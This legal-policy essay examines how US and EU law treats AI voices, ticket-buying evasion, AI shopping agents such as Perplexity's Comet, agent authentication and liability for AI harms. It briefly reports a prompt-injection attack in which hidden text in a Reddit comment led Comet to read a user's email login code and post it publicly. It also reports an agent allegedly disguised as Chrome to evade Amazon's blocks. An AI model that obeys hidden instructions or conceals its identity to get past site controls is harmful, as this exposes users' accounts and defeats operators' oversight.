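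The FCC had the stronger argument from the text, since the clips are recordings and nothing in the TCPA exempts a recording because a person chose it. The Oklahoma judge reached this conclusion 17 months before the FCC did, so it doesn't depend on deference to the agency. However, NorthStar's fallback better matched customers' complaints. An investigator could also check compliance by using a company's phone logs to see whether an agent's calls overlapped, without judging how artificial the call was. But people who simply dislike recorded sales calls would have received more of them.

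### Live agents whose accent software alters

Some call centres now use software that changes an agent's accent while the agent speaks. In 2025, Teleperformance, one of the largest call-centre companies, began using it for agents in India. The TCPA doesn't apply when a customer phones a helpline, but it may apply when the agent calls the customer.

Suppose an agent in Hyderabad phones a man in Ohio to sell him insurance. She chooses every word and speaks live, while software changes her accent to an American one. The FCC's examples don't quite fit her call, because the software doesn't simulate a voice from scratch and, if it keeps her own pitch and tone, doesn't copy anyone else's. The man could still argue that he is hearing the output of an AI model that generates a human voice, which is close to the wording of the 2024 ruling.

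That argument is probably too broad. Mobile networks compress speech into a set of numbers, which the phone at the other end uses to build an approximation of the voice. If a machine's part in producing the sound were enough, nearly every mobile call would have an artificial voice. A more workable test is whether a person is speaking the words as the customer hears them. This test fits both FCC rulings and would leave the agent in Hyderabad outside the rule.

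| Who chooses the words | What the customer hears | Consent needed because of the voice? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI, and an agent reads them aloud | The agent's own voice | No |
| The agent, speaking live | The agent with a different accent | Unsettled, probably not |
| The agent, pressing keys | Recorded clips | Yes, on the FCC's reading |
| The agent, typing | A cloned voice | Yes, on the FCC's reading |
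| An AI | A generated voice | Yes, on the FCC's reading |

In the top row, the TCPA's voice rule doesn't apply even if an AI writes the whole sales pitch, because a person reads it aloud. This mix of AI and human work is easier to classify than an email that an AI drafted and a person edited, because nobody has to decide how much of the wording is the AI's.

The test becomes harder to apply if the software gives every agent the same standard voice. An AI could then take over when an agent goes on a break, and the customer would hear no change. Whether the caller used an artificial voice would depend on the part of the call in question. The company could work this out from its logs, but the customer would have to suspect a switch before asking.

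The plain meaning of "artificial voice" also covers people the TCPA was hardly meant to restrain. The man in Adler and colleagues' example, who can no longer speak fluently, uses an artificial voice whenever he phones a neighbour. In August 2024 the FCC proposed to exempt people who call this way because of a speech or hearing disability.

Customers probably can't apply any of these distinctions by ear. Nadine Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, asked listeners whether recordings were of real people or AI voices. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the voices cloned from real people to be human. At those rates, if half the voices are clones and half are real, a voice judged human has only a 52% chance of being real. Listeners judged 41% of the AI voices that didn't imitate a specific person to be human.

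These were recordings, not phone calls, and a conversation offers other clues, such as the odd rhythm and stress that revealed the systems in Li and colleagues' test. But a caller who plays a clone of a grandson's voice for ten seconds doesn't need to hold a conversation. Enforcement therefore depends on records from the caller or the company that supplied the voice.

### A bots law that doesn't mention bots

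The BOTS Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code, forbids "any person" to get around a security measure or other technological control that a ticket seller uses on a website to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order in which people buy. According to the FTC's *Better Online Ticket Sales Act*, the Act also forbids anyone to sell tickets obtained this way if they took part in the circumvention, could have controlled it, or should have known about it. The Act covers public events at venues with more than 200 seats.

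The prohibition doesn't contain the words "bot", "software" or "automated". The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016*, called the language quite broad and noted that the seller's security measure doesn't have to be particularly robust. Even the FTC, the agency responsible for the Act, has sometimes described it more narrowly. In one post, it told businesses that the Act bans "computer software like bots that game the ticket system".

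The first cases fit that description. In January 2021 the FTC took action against three New York ticket brokers that it accused of using automated software to buy tens of thousands of tickets. They agreed to a judgment of more than $31 million but had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest. The Act had been in force for more than eight years when a March 2025 executive order told the FTC to enforce it rigorously. Until then, the FTC had brought only those cases, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

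| Defendant | FTC action | What the FTC alleged | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three New York brokers | January 2021 | Automated software | Settled for $3.7 million |
| Key Investment Group | August 2025 | More than 13,000 accounts, and software | Judge refused to dismiss |
| Live Nation and Ticketmaster | September 2025 | Letting brokers evade limits, then reselling their tickets | Judge refused to dismiss |
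| Elite Events | July 2026 | Hundreds of human buyers using false accounts | Settled for $300,000 |
| REPS & Company | October 2026 | Thousands of accounts | Recently filed |

### Thirteen thousand accounts

Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland, says it doesn't use bots. In July 2025 it sued to stop the government from treating the use of multiple accounts as a violation, arguing that this went against the Act's text and history (Key Investment Group, 2025). The FTC sued the company the following month.

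The allegations appear in *Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland on 28 April 2026. The FTC alleges that the company and its co-defendants created, bought or otherwise obtained more than 13,000 Ticketmaster accounts. Some belonged to friends and family, while others had invented names and addresses. Most of the details concern these accounts, but the FTC also alleges that the defendants used hundreds of SIM cards, thousands of credit card numbers, services that disguise a computer's network address, and software designed to get around Ticketmaster's controls.

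For one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six tickets, the defendants allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273, an average of 5.6 per account. Every account could therefore have stayed within the limit and passed a check that counted tickets by account. For a Bruce Springsteen show with a limit of four, they allegedly bought 1,530 tickets through 277 accounts, an average of 5.5, so at least some accounts must have exceeded the limit.

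Judge George Russell refused to dismiss the case. He held that the Act "unambiguously applies to 'any person'" and that its popular name can't narrow its text. He added that the harm could be caused by bots, by people who write the code for bots, or by people who work together to achieve the same result. Two senators, one of whom had drafted the law, told him that they had never meant to confine it to bots. He also rejected the argument that the Act is too vague to apply to people who don't use bots.

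In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *FTC Sues Ticket Reseller Key Investment Group, Alleging Illegal Tactics*, Key Investment Group objected that anyone who buys more than four tickets or uses more than one account could now be breaking federal law. The Act is narrower, because a buyer must also circumvent a control. A couple who each buy four tickets through their own accounts haven't disguised anything, but a man who invents a second customer with a new phone number so that the website doesn't recognise him probably has. Someone who opens a second account in his own name is a harder case, and the judge left the details of the accounts and SIM cards for a later stage. Because he had to assume that the FTC's allegations were true, his ruling doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

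The Elite Events case shows more clearly that the Act can apply to manual buying. The FTC alleged that this Georgia broker employed hundreds of agents, many abroad, who used false accounts, virtual credit cards and browsers that let one person run several sessions. According to the complaint (FTC, 2026), the broker exceeded limits of four to eight tickets at more than 2,400 events and bought over 86,000 tickets, an average of about 36 per event. MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Ticket Broker Over Bulk Buying Tactics* reports that the broker used 75 accounts to buy 277 tickets to a Metallica concert.

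A company can avoid liability under California's 2019 bot law by replacing its bots with a hundred paid writers. Elite Events used hundreds of paid buyers in place of ticket bots and still agreed to a $10.7 million penalty, though it has to pay only $300,000 unless it misrepresented its finances.

In the newest and largest case, which the FTC announced on 15 October 2026, the agency accuses REPS & Company of buying millions of tickets by evading purchase limits (*FTC Sues Ticket Broker REPS & Company Over Illegal Ticket-Buying Tactics*, 2026). WSOC TV's *US government tries to crack down on alleged resale ticket schemes* (2026) puts the number at more than 18 million and says the suit involves thousands of accounts.

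### A seller that may not want its limit enforced

Key Investment Group also argued that Ticketmaster had known of its methods since at least 2018 and approved of them. Judge Russell replied that whether the Act applies doesn't depend on how vigorously a seller enforces its policies, but he left open whether Ticketmaster had condoned the purchases. If Ticketmaster had, a broker could argue that buying tickets with the seller's permission isn't circumvention.

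The FTC made similar allegations itself in September 2025, when it and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation. The FTC quotes an internal email in which a senior executive wrote that the companies "turn a blind eye as a matter of policy" to brokers who break the limits. An internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the FTC also alleges that in 2021 the companies decided against checking buyers' identities through a third party because the technology was "too effective".

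Ticketmaster has a reason to tolerate brokers, since it earns one fee when it first sells a ticket and another when a broker resells that ticket on Ticketmaster's site. The FTC puts the company's resale fees from 2019 to 2024 at $3.7 billion. The case against Ticketmaster relies on the Act's ban on selling tickets obtained by circumvention and on claims about hidden fees.

Live Nation told the California court that the Maryland ruling "only bolsters" its case for dismissal, Music Business Worldwide's *Live Nation says court ruling against ticket broker supports the company's bid* (2026) reports. The California judge still let the case go ahead on 28 September. The companies must now hand over internal records, according to Houghton's *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules* (2026).

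In its formal answer in October, Live Nation argued that Congress meant to protect ticket sellers, not to punish them when a broker finds a loophole. The company claimed that Ticketmaster blocked nearly 260 million bot attempts a day in 2025 (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*). It also pointed out that a seller with no purchase limits faces no liability under the Act, so holding sellers liable could encourage them to drop their limits.

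That is a weakness in the Act, although the threat may be exaggerated. Artists often want limits, and a seller that fears liability could instead refuse to resell tickets from brokers it knows have broken those limits. On 19 November the FTC and the states asked the judge to strike out ten of Live Nation's twelve remaining defences. They have proposed a trial in April 2028, while Live Nation wants October (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation Legal Tracker*).

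### What each trigger requires

To win a case under the BOTS Act, the FTC has to show that a seller posted a limit, that a technological control enforced it, and that the defendant got around the control. It can prove this with account records, payment cards and network addresses. The FTC doesn't need to know whether a person, a script or an AI agent bought the tickets, so better AI doesn't make the legal question harder.

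The Act does depend on the seller setting a rule. If a concert has no ticket limit, a tout with 500 agents can buy every seat without violating the Act. If the limit applies to each account, someone enforcing it still has to find out which accounts belong to the same buyer, which is the problem that personhood credentials are meant to solve. The TCPA, by contrast, protects people who have never set any rule, since silence doesn't count as consent.

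A bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 196, would make automation partly relevant again. It would add a ban on using "an application that performs automated tasks" to circumvent a site's posted purchasing rules when buying tickets. Prosecutors could then act against automated buying even if the site had built no control to enforce its rule. But they would have to show that the buyer used such an application, and the new clause would not cover people who broke the same rule by hand.

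The BOTS Act's functional trigger doesn't explain why it was so rarely enforced for so long. Only the FTC and state attorneys general can enforce it, so a fan who misses out on a ticket can't sue. The brokers that settled under the Act paid about 12% of their penalties in 2021 and 3% in 2026. Under the TCPA, each recipient can sue, and a company that makes 10,000 AI calls without consent risks $5 million in damages even if it didn't know it was breaking the law. Giving fans a right to sue would make the BOTS Act a stronger deterrent without changing what it forbids.

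The TCPA's trigger made good sense in 1991, when a recorded voice was a sign of cheap mass calling. One machine could call thousands of homes, while a live agent could talk to only one person at a time. An AI caller still fits that pattern, but a human agent with altered speech costs about as much per call as any other agent. A rule that covered such agents would restrict calls that are no cheaper to make in bulk than other live calls.

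The national do-not-call register already bars most telemarketers from calling listed numbers, whether a person or a machine is speaking. It doesn't cover political calls, so when a call using a cloned voice reaches mobile phones before an election, the people who answer have a legal claim under the voice rule but not under the register.

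## Amazon v. Perplexity: an AI agent that shops through its user's account

Amazon objects that an AI agent from Perplexity, an AI search company, shops in its store without identifying itself, after Amazon has refused it access. The dispute would arise even if the agent bought a single kettle at full price, whereas a ticket broker with 13,000 accounts is evading a limit on how much one buyer can buy.

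According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon traces the problem to November 2024, when Perplexity's "Buy with Pro" tool allegedly placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that Perplexity agreed to stop, then started again when it released Comet, a web browser with an AI agent called the Assistant. The Assistant shops through the customer's own logged-in account. Amazon says that it detected this in August 2025 and that Perplexity responded with new versions designed to avoid detection.

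Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025 under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, two anti-hacking laws that also allow civil claims. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that the complaint alleged Comet disguised itself as Google Chrome. Amazon called this a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in MLex's *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser* (2025).

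### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Ruth has logged in to Amazon in Comet and asks the Assistant to buy a kettle for under $40. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the Assistant does this. The browser on Ruth's laptop loads an Amazon page. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back an instruction, such as to search for "kettle". The Assistant carries it out in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon. This repeats until the browser submits an order with Ruth's saved card and address.

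| What reaches Amazon | Ruth clicks | The Assistant clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Ruth's home connection | Ruth's home connection |
| Login | Ruth's account | Ruth's account |
| Browser name | Chrome, Amazon alleges | Chrome, Amazon alleges |
| Card and delivery address | Ruth's | Ruth's |
| Mouse movement and timing | Human | May differ, if Amazon records it |

The browser name comes from the *user-agent string*, a line of text that a browser sends with every request. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Amazon therefore has to use mouse movements and timing to judge whether the Assistant is browsing, with all the errors of process-based CAPTCHAs.

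The most important difference is that when the Assistant shops, screenshots of Ruth's account go to Perplexity. Ruth may not realise this, and the table leaves it out because Amazon can't observe it from its own servers.

### The case for refusing agents and the case for admitting them

Amazon's main argument is that a shop may choose which businesses it deals with, and it can't refuse an agent it can't recognise. A spokesperson said that third-party shopping applications "should operate openly and respect service provider decisions", and compared them to food delivery apps, which have the same obligations to restaurants (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon also objects that Comet sends sensitive data to Perplexity (Bloomberg Law, *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case*, 2026) and that agents interfere with personalised recommendations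 it has built up "over decades" (ConsumerAffairs, *Battle of the robots*).

Perplexity replies that the shopper is Ruth, who is allowed to buy a kettle and may use whatever software she likes to do it. In its opening brief in the appeal, the company argued that an agent directed to shop acts no differently from a person using a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). In *Bullying is Not Innovation*, a statement published on the day of the lawsuit, Perplexity said that an agent should have the same permissions as its user, and that a business should not discriminate between customers by the AI they choose. The company also says that Comet keeps passwords on the user's device.

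On this view, a label mainly gives Amazon a way to discriminate. Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and earns money from advertising that an agent can skip. Perplexity told the court that Amazon wanted to stifle rival tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

Amazon's comparison with delivery apps is loose. A delivery app advertises a restaurant to the public and comes between the restaurant and all its customers, whereas the Assistant carries out one customer's instructions in her own account. It is more like a personal shopper who carries a customer's store card. But a shop can generally turn away a personal shopper too, so acting for a customer doesn't by itself give Perplexity a right to access Amazon's site.

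Amazon's conduct also weakens its position. Its "Buy For Me" tool places orders on other retailers' websites for Amazon customers, and CNBC reported in January 2026 that some independent retailers had found their products listed there without their consent. Perplexity's fear of discrimination also looks justified. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, in September 2026 and reportedly plans to block Google's and OpenAI's.

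### Permission from Ruth and permission from Amazon

Ruth's permission covers what the Assistant may do with her account and money, while Amazon's covers who may use its website. Comet had Ruth's permission but not Amazon's. Conversely, an agent that Amazon has approved would be acting without Ruth's permission if it ordered a kettle she never asked for.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform can revoke a company's access even when users have willingly given that company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this to AI agents before Amazon sued. In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney did so, finding that Comet lacked Amazon's authorisation whatever its users had permitted, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate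 State, Federal Law* (2026). She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to keep Perplexity's agents out of Amazon accounts until the case was decided, though she thought the question was close. *Who's Really at the Keyboard* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) explains that the order never took effect because the courts suspended it during the appeal.

Stockopedia reports that at the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. The court's 4 August decision rejected that description and cancelled the injunction. It held that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The Assistant can't have violated the CFAA either, because the law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without permission, and the court called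 the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

The judges also worried about ordinary users like Ruth. The CFAA is a criminal law as well as a civil one, so Amazon's reading could have exposed them to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. Courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. The court added that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

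The ruling doesn't establish that Ruth's permission is enough. As the law firm ZwillGen points out, the court decided only who had accessed the computers and didn't reach the question of authorisation. The ruling also depends heavily on where the browser runs. If Perplexity ran the same browser in its own data centre, its computers would contact Amazon's directly and the result might be different, even though Ruth would get the same kettle and Perplexity would still see her account pages. WSGR Data Advisor advises companies to avoid such direct connections, which reduces their legal risk but doesn't make Ruth's data any safer.

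In comments published with McCarthy's article, the legal scholar Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. Goldman asks whether, by the reasoning in the Perplexity case, Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers who ran the software. He expects courts to examine how much a supplier does to help its users, and he expects this to lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

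### Back to the terms of service

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that conflicted with evidence from its own servers. Constantin describes this complaint, like the block on Muse, as relying on contract law instead of hacking law. But Amazon would also gain a lot by showing that Perplexity's servers do contact its own directly, since the August ruling relied on the premise that they don't.

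The appeals court said in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A contract claim can succeed even if a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cite LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. LinkedIn lost a CFAA appeal but later won on its user agreement and obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction. However, Amazon's terms most clearly bind its customers. Amazon could suspend Ruth's account, but it would then lose a customer. To win against Perplexity, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity had itself agreed to the terms, or bring another claim, such as wrongful interference with its customer contracts.

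Amazon took the contractual approach with Muse, Meta's AI agent. Websites usually ask automated visitors to stay away by listing their user-agent names in a file called robots.txt. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) reports that Muse had no user-agent name. Muse users instead saw a popup stating that access by "an unauthorized AI agent" violated Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon must have recognised Muse by other signs, so a website can sometimes detect an agent that has no user-agent name.

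Amazon can impose such rules more easily on the merchants who sell through its site, because they have signed a business agreement. Since 4 March 2026, their automated systems have had to identify themselves and stop if Amazon asks, according to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*. Merchants also have more to lose than a shopper like Ruth, who can buy her kettle somewhere else, because hiding an agent puts their whole business at risk.

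### How an agent can sign its requests

An agent may also give a false name, because anyone can copy a user-agent string. *Web Bot Auth*, which an internet standards group has been drafting since 2025, replaces the name with a digital signature.

The operator creates a private and a public key, as a phone does for a personhood credential, and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its website. Before the agent requests a page, its software writes a short text containing the site's address, the time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key. It signs this text with the private key and sends the text and signature with the request, usually along with a pointer to the operator's website. The site looks up the public key and uses it to check that the signature matches the text. The check fails if someone has changed even one character. It also fails if the signature was made for another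 shop, because the text contains that shop's address. The expiry time limits how long a thief can reuse a stolen signature.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, helped develop the standard. In 2025 it began listing "signed agents", which act on a user's instructions, separately from ordinary crawlers. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests that year. Amazon's cloud division also adopted the standard, both for agents run on its service and in the firewall it sells to websites, so Amazon already has the technology to recognise agents that identify themselves.

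A valid signature is strong evidence of which operator sent a request, but a missing signature does little to show whether the visitor is a person or an agent, because people don't sign their requests either. Suppose 900 people and 100 agents visit a shop, and 60 of the agents sign. The shop can identify those 60 with near certainty. Of the other 940 visitors, 40 are agents, or about 4%, and the shop can't use signatures to pick them out. If the shop then blocks every signed agent and their operators stop signing, it can no longer identify those 60 either, and 10% of its 1,000 unsigned visitors are agents.

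Operators will therefore sign only if they benefit, such as by facing fewer CAPTCHAs. A law could make signing compulsory, but if shops could still refuse agents for any reason, honest operators would lose customers to those who hid their agents. Perplexity's objection to labels would be much weaker if shops could refuse a signed agent only for something the agent had done, such as ignoring a limit on requests.

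Comet also presents a technical problem, because a private key stored in every copy of a browser will sooner or later leak, and then any program can sign as Comet. An operator can guard a key on its own servers, so Perplexity could avoid the problem by having its servers sign each of the Assistant's requests.

### Proving what the user asked for

A Web Bot Auth signature shows, for example, that a request came from Perplexity, but it doesn't show that Ruth wanted a kettle. World's AgentKit shows that a unique person is behind an agent without revealing that person's name. Amazon can't tell from either one how much the agent may spend.

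*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by Tobin South and colleagues, addresses this by extending the system behind buttons such as "Sign in with Google", in which a trusted service issues digital tokens that a website can check. One token identifies the user, a second describes the agent, and a third records what the user has authorised the agent to do. Ruth's third token might allow only one purchase, made today, of up to $40. If the agent tried to buy a $90 kettle, Amazon could refuse the order before charging her card.

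The limits in such a token have to be precise enough for software to enforce, but people give vague instructions like "a good kettle", which is harder to check than a price. The shop also has to accept the tokens. Even if a token proves to Amazon that Ruth has given permission, Amazon still has to give its own.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose an identifier for each running instance of an AI, such as a single chat session. The identifier would link to information about the system, including any safety certificates and past incidents. If an agent began placing hundreds of mistaken orders, a shop could use the identifier to find out whom to ask to shut it down. As with signatures, an operator who wants to avoid scrutiny can omit the identifier, so Chan and colleagues look at how the parties an agent deals with could encourage operators to include it.

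### What Amazon needs to know about the shopper

Amazon can limit server load without a rule about AI. If the Assistant opens 40 product pages in a minute to compare kettles, Amazon can cap every account at 30 a minute. The cap will slow down a few very fast people, but Amazon doesn't have to tell them apart from AI agents. California's law of trespass to computer systems takes a similar approach. Since a 2003 dispute over mass emails to Intel's staff, it has generally required the intruder to damage a system or impair how it works.

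Most security rules can also be about conduct. A ban on storing other people's passwords without their consent would cover a careless human assistant as well as an AI company. Amazon accuses Muse of capturing customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse uses them without being able to see them. An auditor could settle this dispute by checking how Meta's systems handle passwords, without needing a label on Muse's requests.

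One security risk specific to AI agents is that a seller can hide text in a product description that a person won't notice but a language model may follow as an instruction. In August 2025, researchers at Brave, a rival browser maker, used hidden text in a Reddit comment to make Comet read a login code from a user's email and post it publicly. A shop that knew an agent was visiting could remove hidden text or ask the account holder to confirm the order. But Perplexity can better prevent such attacks, because its agent faces the same risk on every website and Perplexity already knows the agent is an AI.

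When an order is wrong, Amazon mainly needs to know whether it binds the account holder. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract for someone even if no person reviewed it. If the Assistant orders two kettles instead of one, Amazon can apply its usual returns policy, as it would if Ruth had clicked twice. Whether Perplexity should pay the return postage is between Perplexity and Ruth, and depends on what she told the Assistant to do.

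Advertising gives Amazon its strongest reason to want to know whether a shopper is an AI. Amazon earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay each time someone clicks on a sponsored listing. Suppose a click costs $1 and people click ten times for every purchase, so sellers pay $10 per sale. If the Assistant opens 20 sponsored listings before it buys one kettle, sellers pay $20 for the same sale. Amazon could instead charge sellers $10 per sale, and then it would not need to know whether a person or an AI clicked.

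That would solve the billing problem, but Amazon would still lose Ruth's attention. While she looks for a kettle, she might notice an advertisement for a toaster and buy that too, whereas the Assistant is shopping only for the kettle. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Amine Allouah and colleagues, 2025) found that AI shoppers in a simulated store tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored. According to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, the analyst Eric Seufert argues that retailers resist agents because they want to control the customer relationship and make money from advertising. A rule that made agents identify themselves would protect that business. But Ruth can already hide many of the same advertisements with an ad blocker, without having to tell Amazon.

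## Who pays when an AI causes harm

Some mistakes by an AI are easy to undo, since Amazon can take back Ruth's second kettle, but others can lose someone their job or put them in hospital. Anyone harmed this way needs someone to sue who can pay. Under *negligence*, people and companies pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof that it was careless. Under *strict liability*, taking care is no defence, so a demolition firm pays for a neighbour's broken windows however carefully it set the explosives. *Vicarious liability* makes an employer pay for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if it chose and trained them well.

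An AI has no money and nobody can sue it, so a person or a company has to pay. Deciding who should pay is difficult when everyone involved was careful. A pharmacist who gives dangerous advice is negligent, and vicarious liability makes the employer pay. If a chatbot gives the same advice, the law doesn't treat it as an employee who has committed a wrong. The customer has to show that some person or company was careless, perhaps years earlier when choosing training data, and possibly nobody was.

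### A refund from Air Canada

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It suggested buying a ticket at the normal price and claiming the discount afterwards. According to DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot also linked to a page that contradicted this advice. Air Canada refused to give a refund. On 14 February 2024 the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages.

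The tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, it found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave false information through the chatbot, and that Moffatt relied on the information and lost money. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity" and rejected the argument. Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked, but the tribunal didn't need to know, because the result would have been the same if the false information had been on a web page.

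*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is a modest precedent that doesn't bind other courts. The lawyer Barry Sookman (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024) calls it an incremental development of the law on automated tools, and the legal scholar Steve Hedley (*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, 2024) found its analysis rather superficial. Carelessness was also easy to establish, because the airline's own website contradicted the chatbot. A company that could show months of careful testing would have a better defence.

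### Job applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. In February 2023 he sued Workday, which replied that it only sells software. American laws against job discrimination bind employers, but they define an employer to include "any agent" of one. On 12 July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a task they traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

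At the hearing, Lin had asked about an imaginary vendor that secretly designs its software to screen out everyone who attended a historically black college. The employers using it don't know, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law doesn't cover vendors, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. She wrote that separating software from human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024).

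Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination because he hadn't alleged facts showing that Workday intended its tools to discriminate. The surviving claims allege *disparate impact*, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group, regardless of intent. Courts can apply that test to software without having to find intent in the software.

Before he could see any of Workday's records, Mobley had to show it was plausible that software was rejecting him. He relied partly on timing, since he had applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within the hour. A vendor could easily remove that clue by holding rejections until ten the next morning, when they would look like a recruiter's. Convergence can therefore make it harder to start a case, though once one is under way, the court can order the company to hand over its logs.

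No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. On 16 May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday then argued that job applicants can't bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. Lin rejected that argument on 6 March 2026. Heather Bussing plays down the importance of that ruling in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. On 22 June, Lin also refused to dismiss a claim that the software treats gaps in employment as a sign of disability, Matthew Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at job qualifications.

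More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November Workday asked Judge Lin to break up that group and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. To belong to the group, applicants must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them, and Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. In the plaintiffs' declarations, Workday counts 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers.

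Although Lin refused to distinguish between software and people, the parties are now arguing about which of the two acted, because thousands of people can sue together only if the same practice affected them all. Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions, so a court would have to examine each job separately.

Suppose 200 people apply for a job, and software ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 40 applications and rejects the other 160 with one click. The recruiter formally rejected all 160, but the ranking determined which ones. If the top 40 include 32 of the 120 applicants under 40 and 8 of the 80 aged 40 or over, the recruiter read applications from 27% of the younger group and 10% of the older group. A court can compare those rates without deciding whether the software or the recruiter rejected the applicants. But it needs the applicants' ages, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs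 obtained doesn't include them.

### Two European directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier to prove. It would have kept each country's fault-based law but changed the rules of evidence when an AI was involved.

Suppose a recruitment system rejects a woman in Lyon, and she suspects that its developer trained it on poor data. The AI Act classes most recruitment systems as high-risk. A court could have ordered the developer to disclose evidence if her claim was plausible and she had already tried to get the evidence herself. If the developer disobeyed, the court would have presumed that the developer had breached its duty of care.

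The proposal also included a presumption of causation. The woman would have had to prove that the developer breached a relevant duty, such as the AI Act's requirements on training data, and that the system's output led to her loss. If it was also reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the developer proved otherwise. Without this presumption, she would have to trace how bad data changed one score inside a complicated model.

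The proposal did not handle cases where a person and an AI both contributed to the harm well. Its recitals excluded harm caused by a person who had merely taken an AI's advice into account, on the grounds that such harm has an ordinary human cause. If a recruiter had looked at the system's score and then rejected the woman himself, she would have lost both kinds of help. Companies would therefore have had a reason to add a person at the end of the process just to approve the system's decisions.

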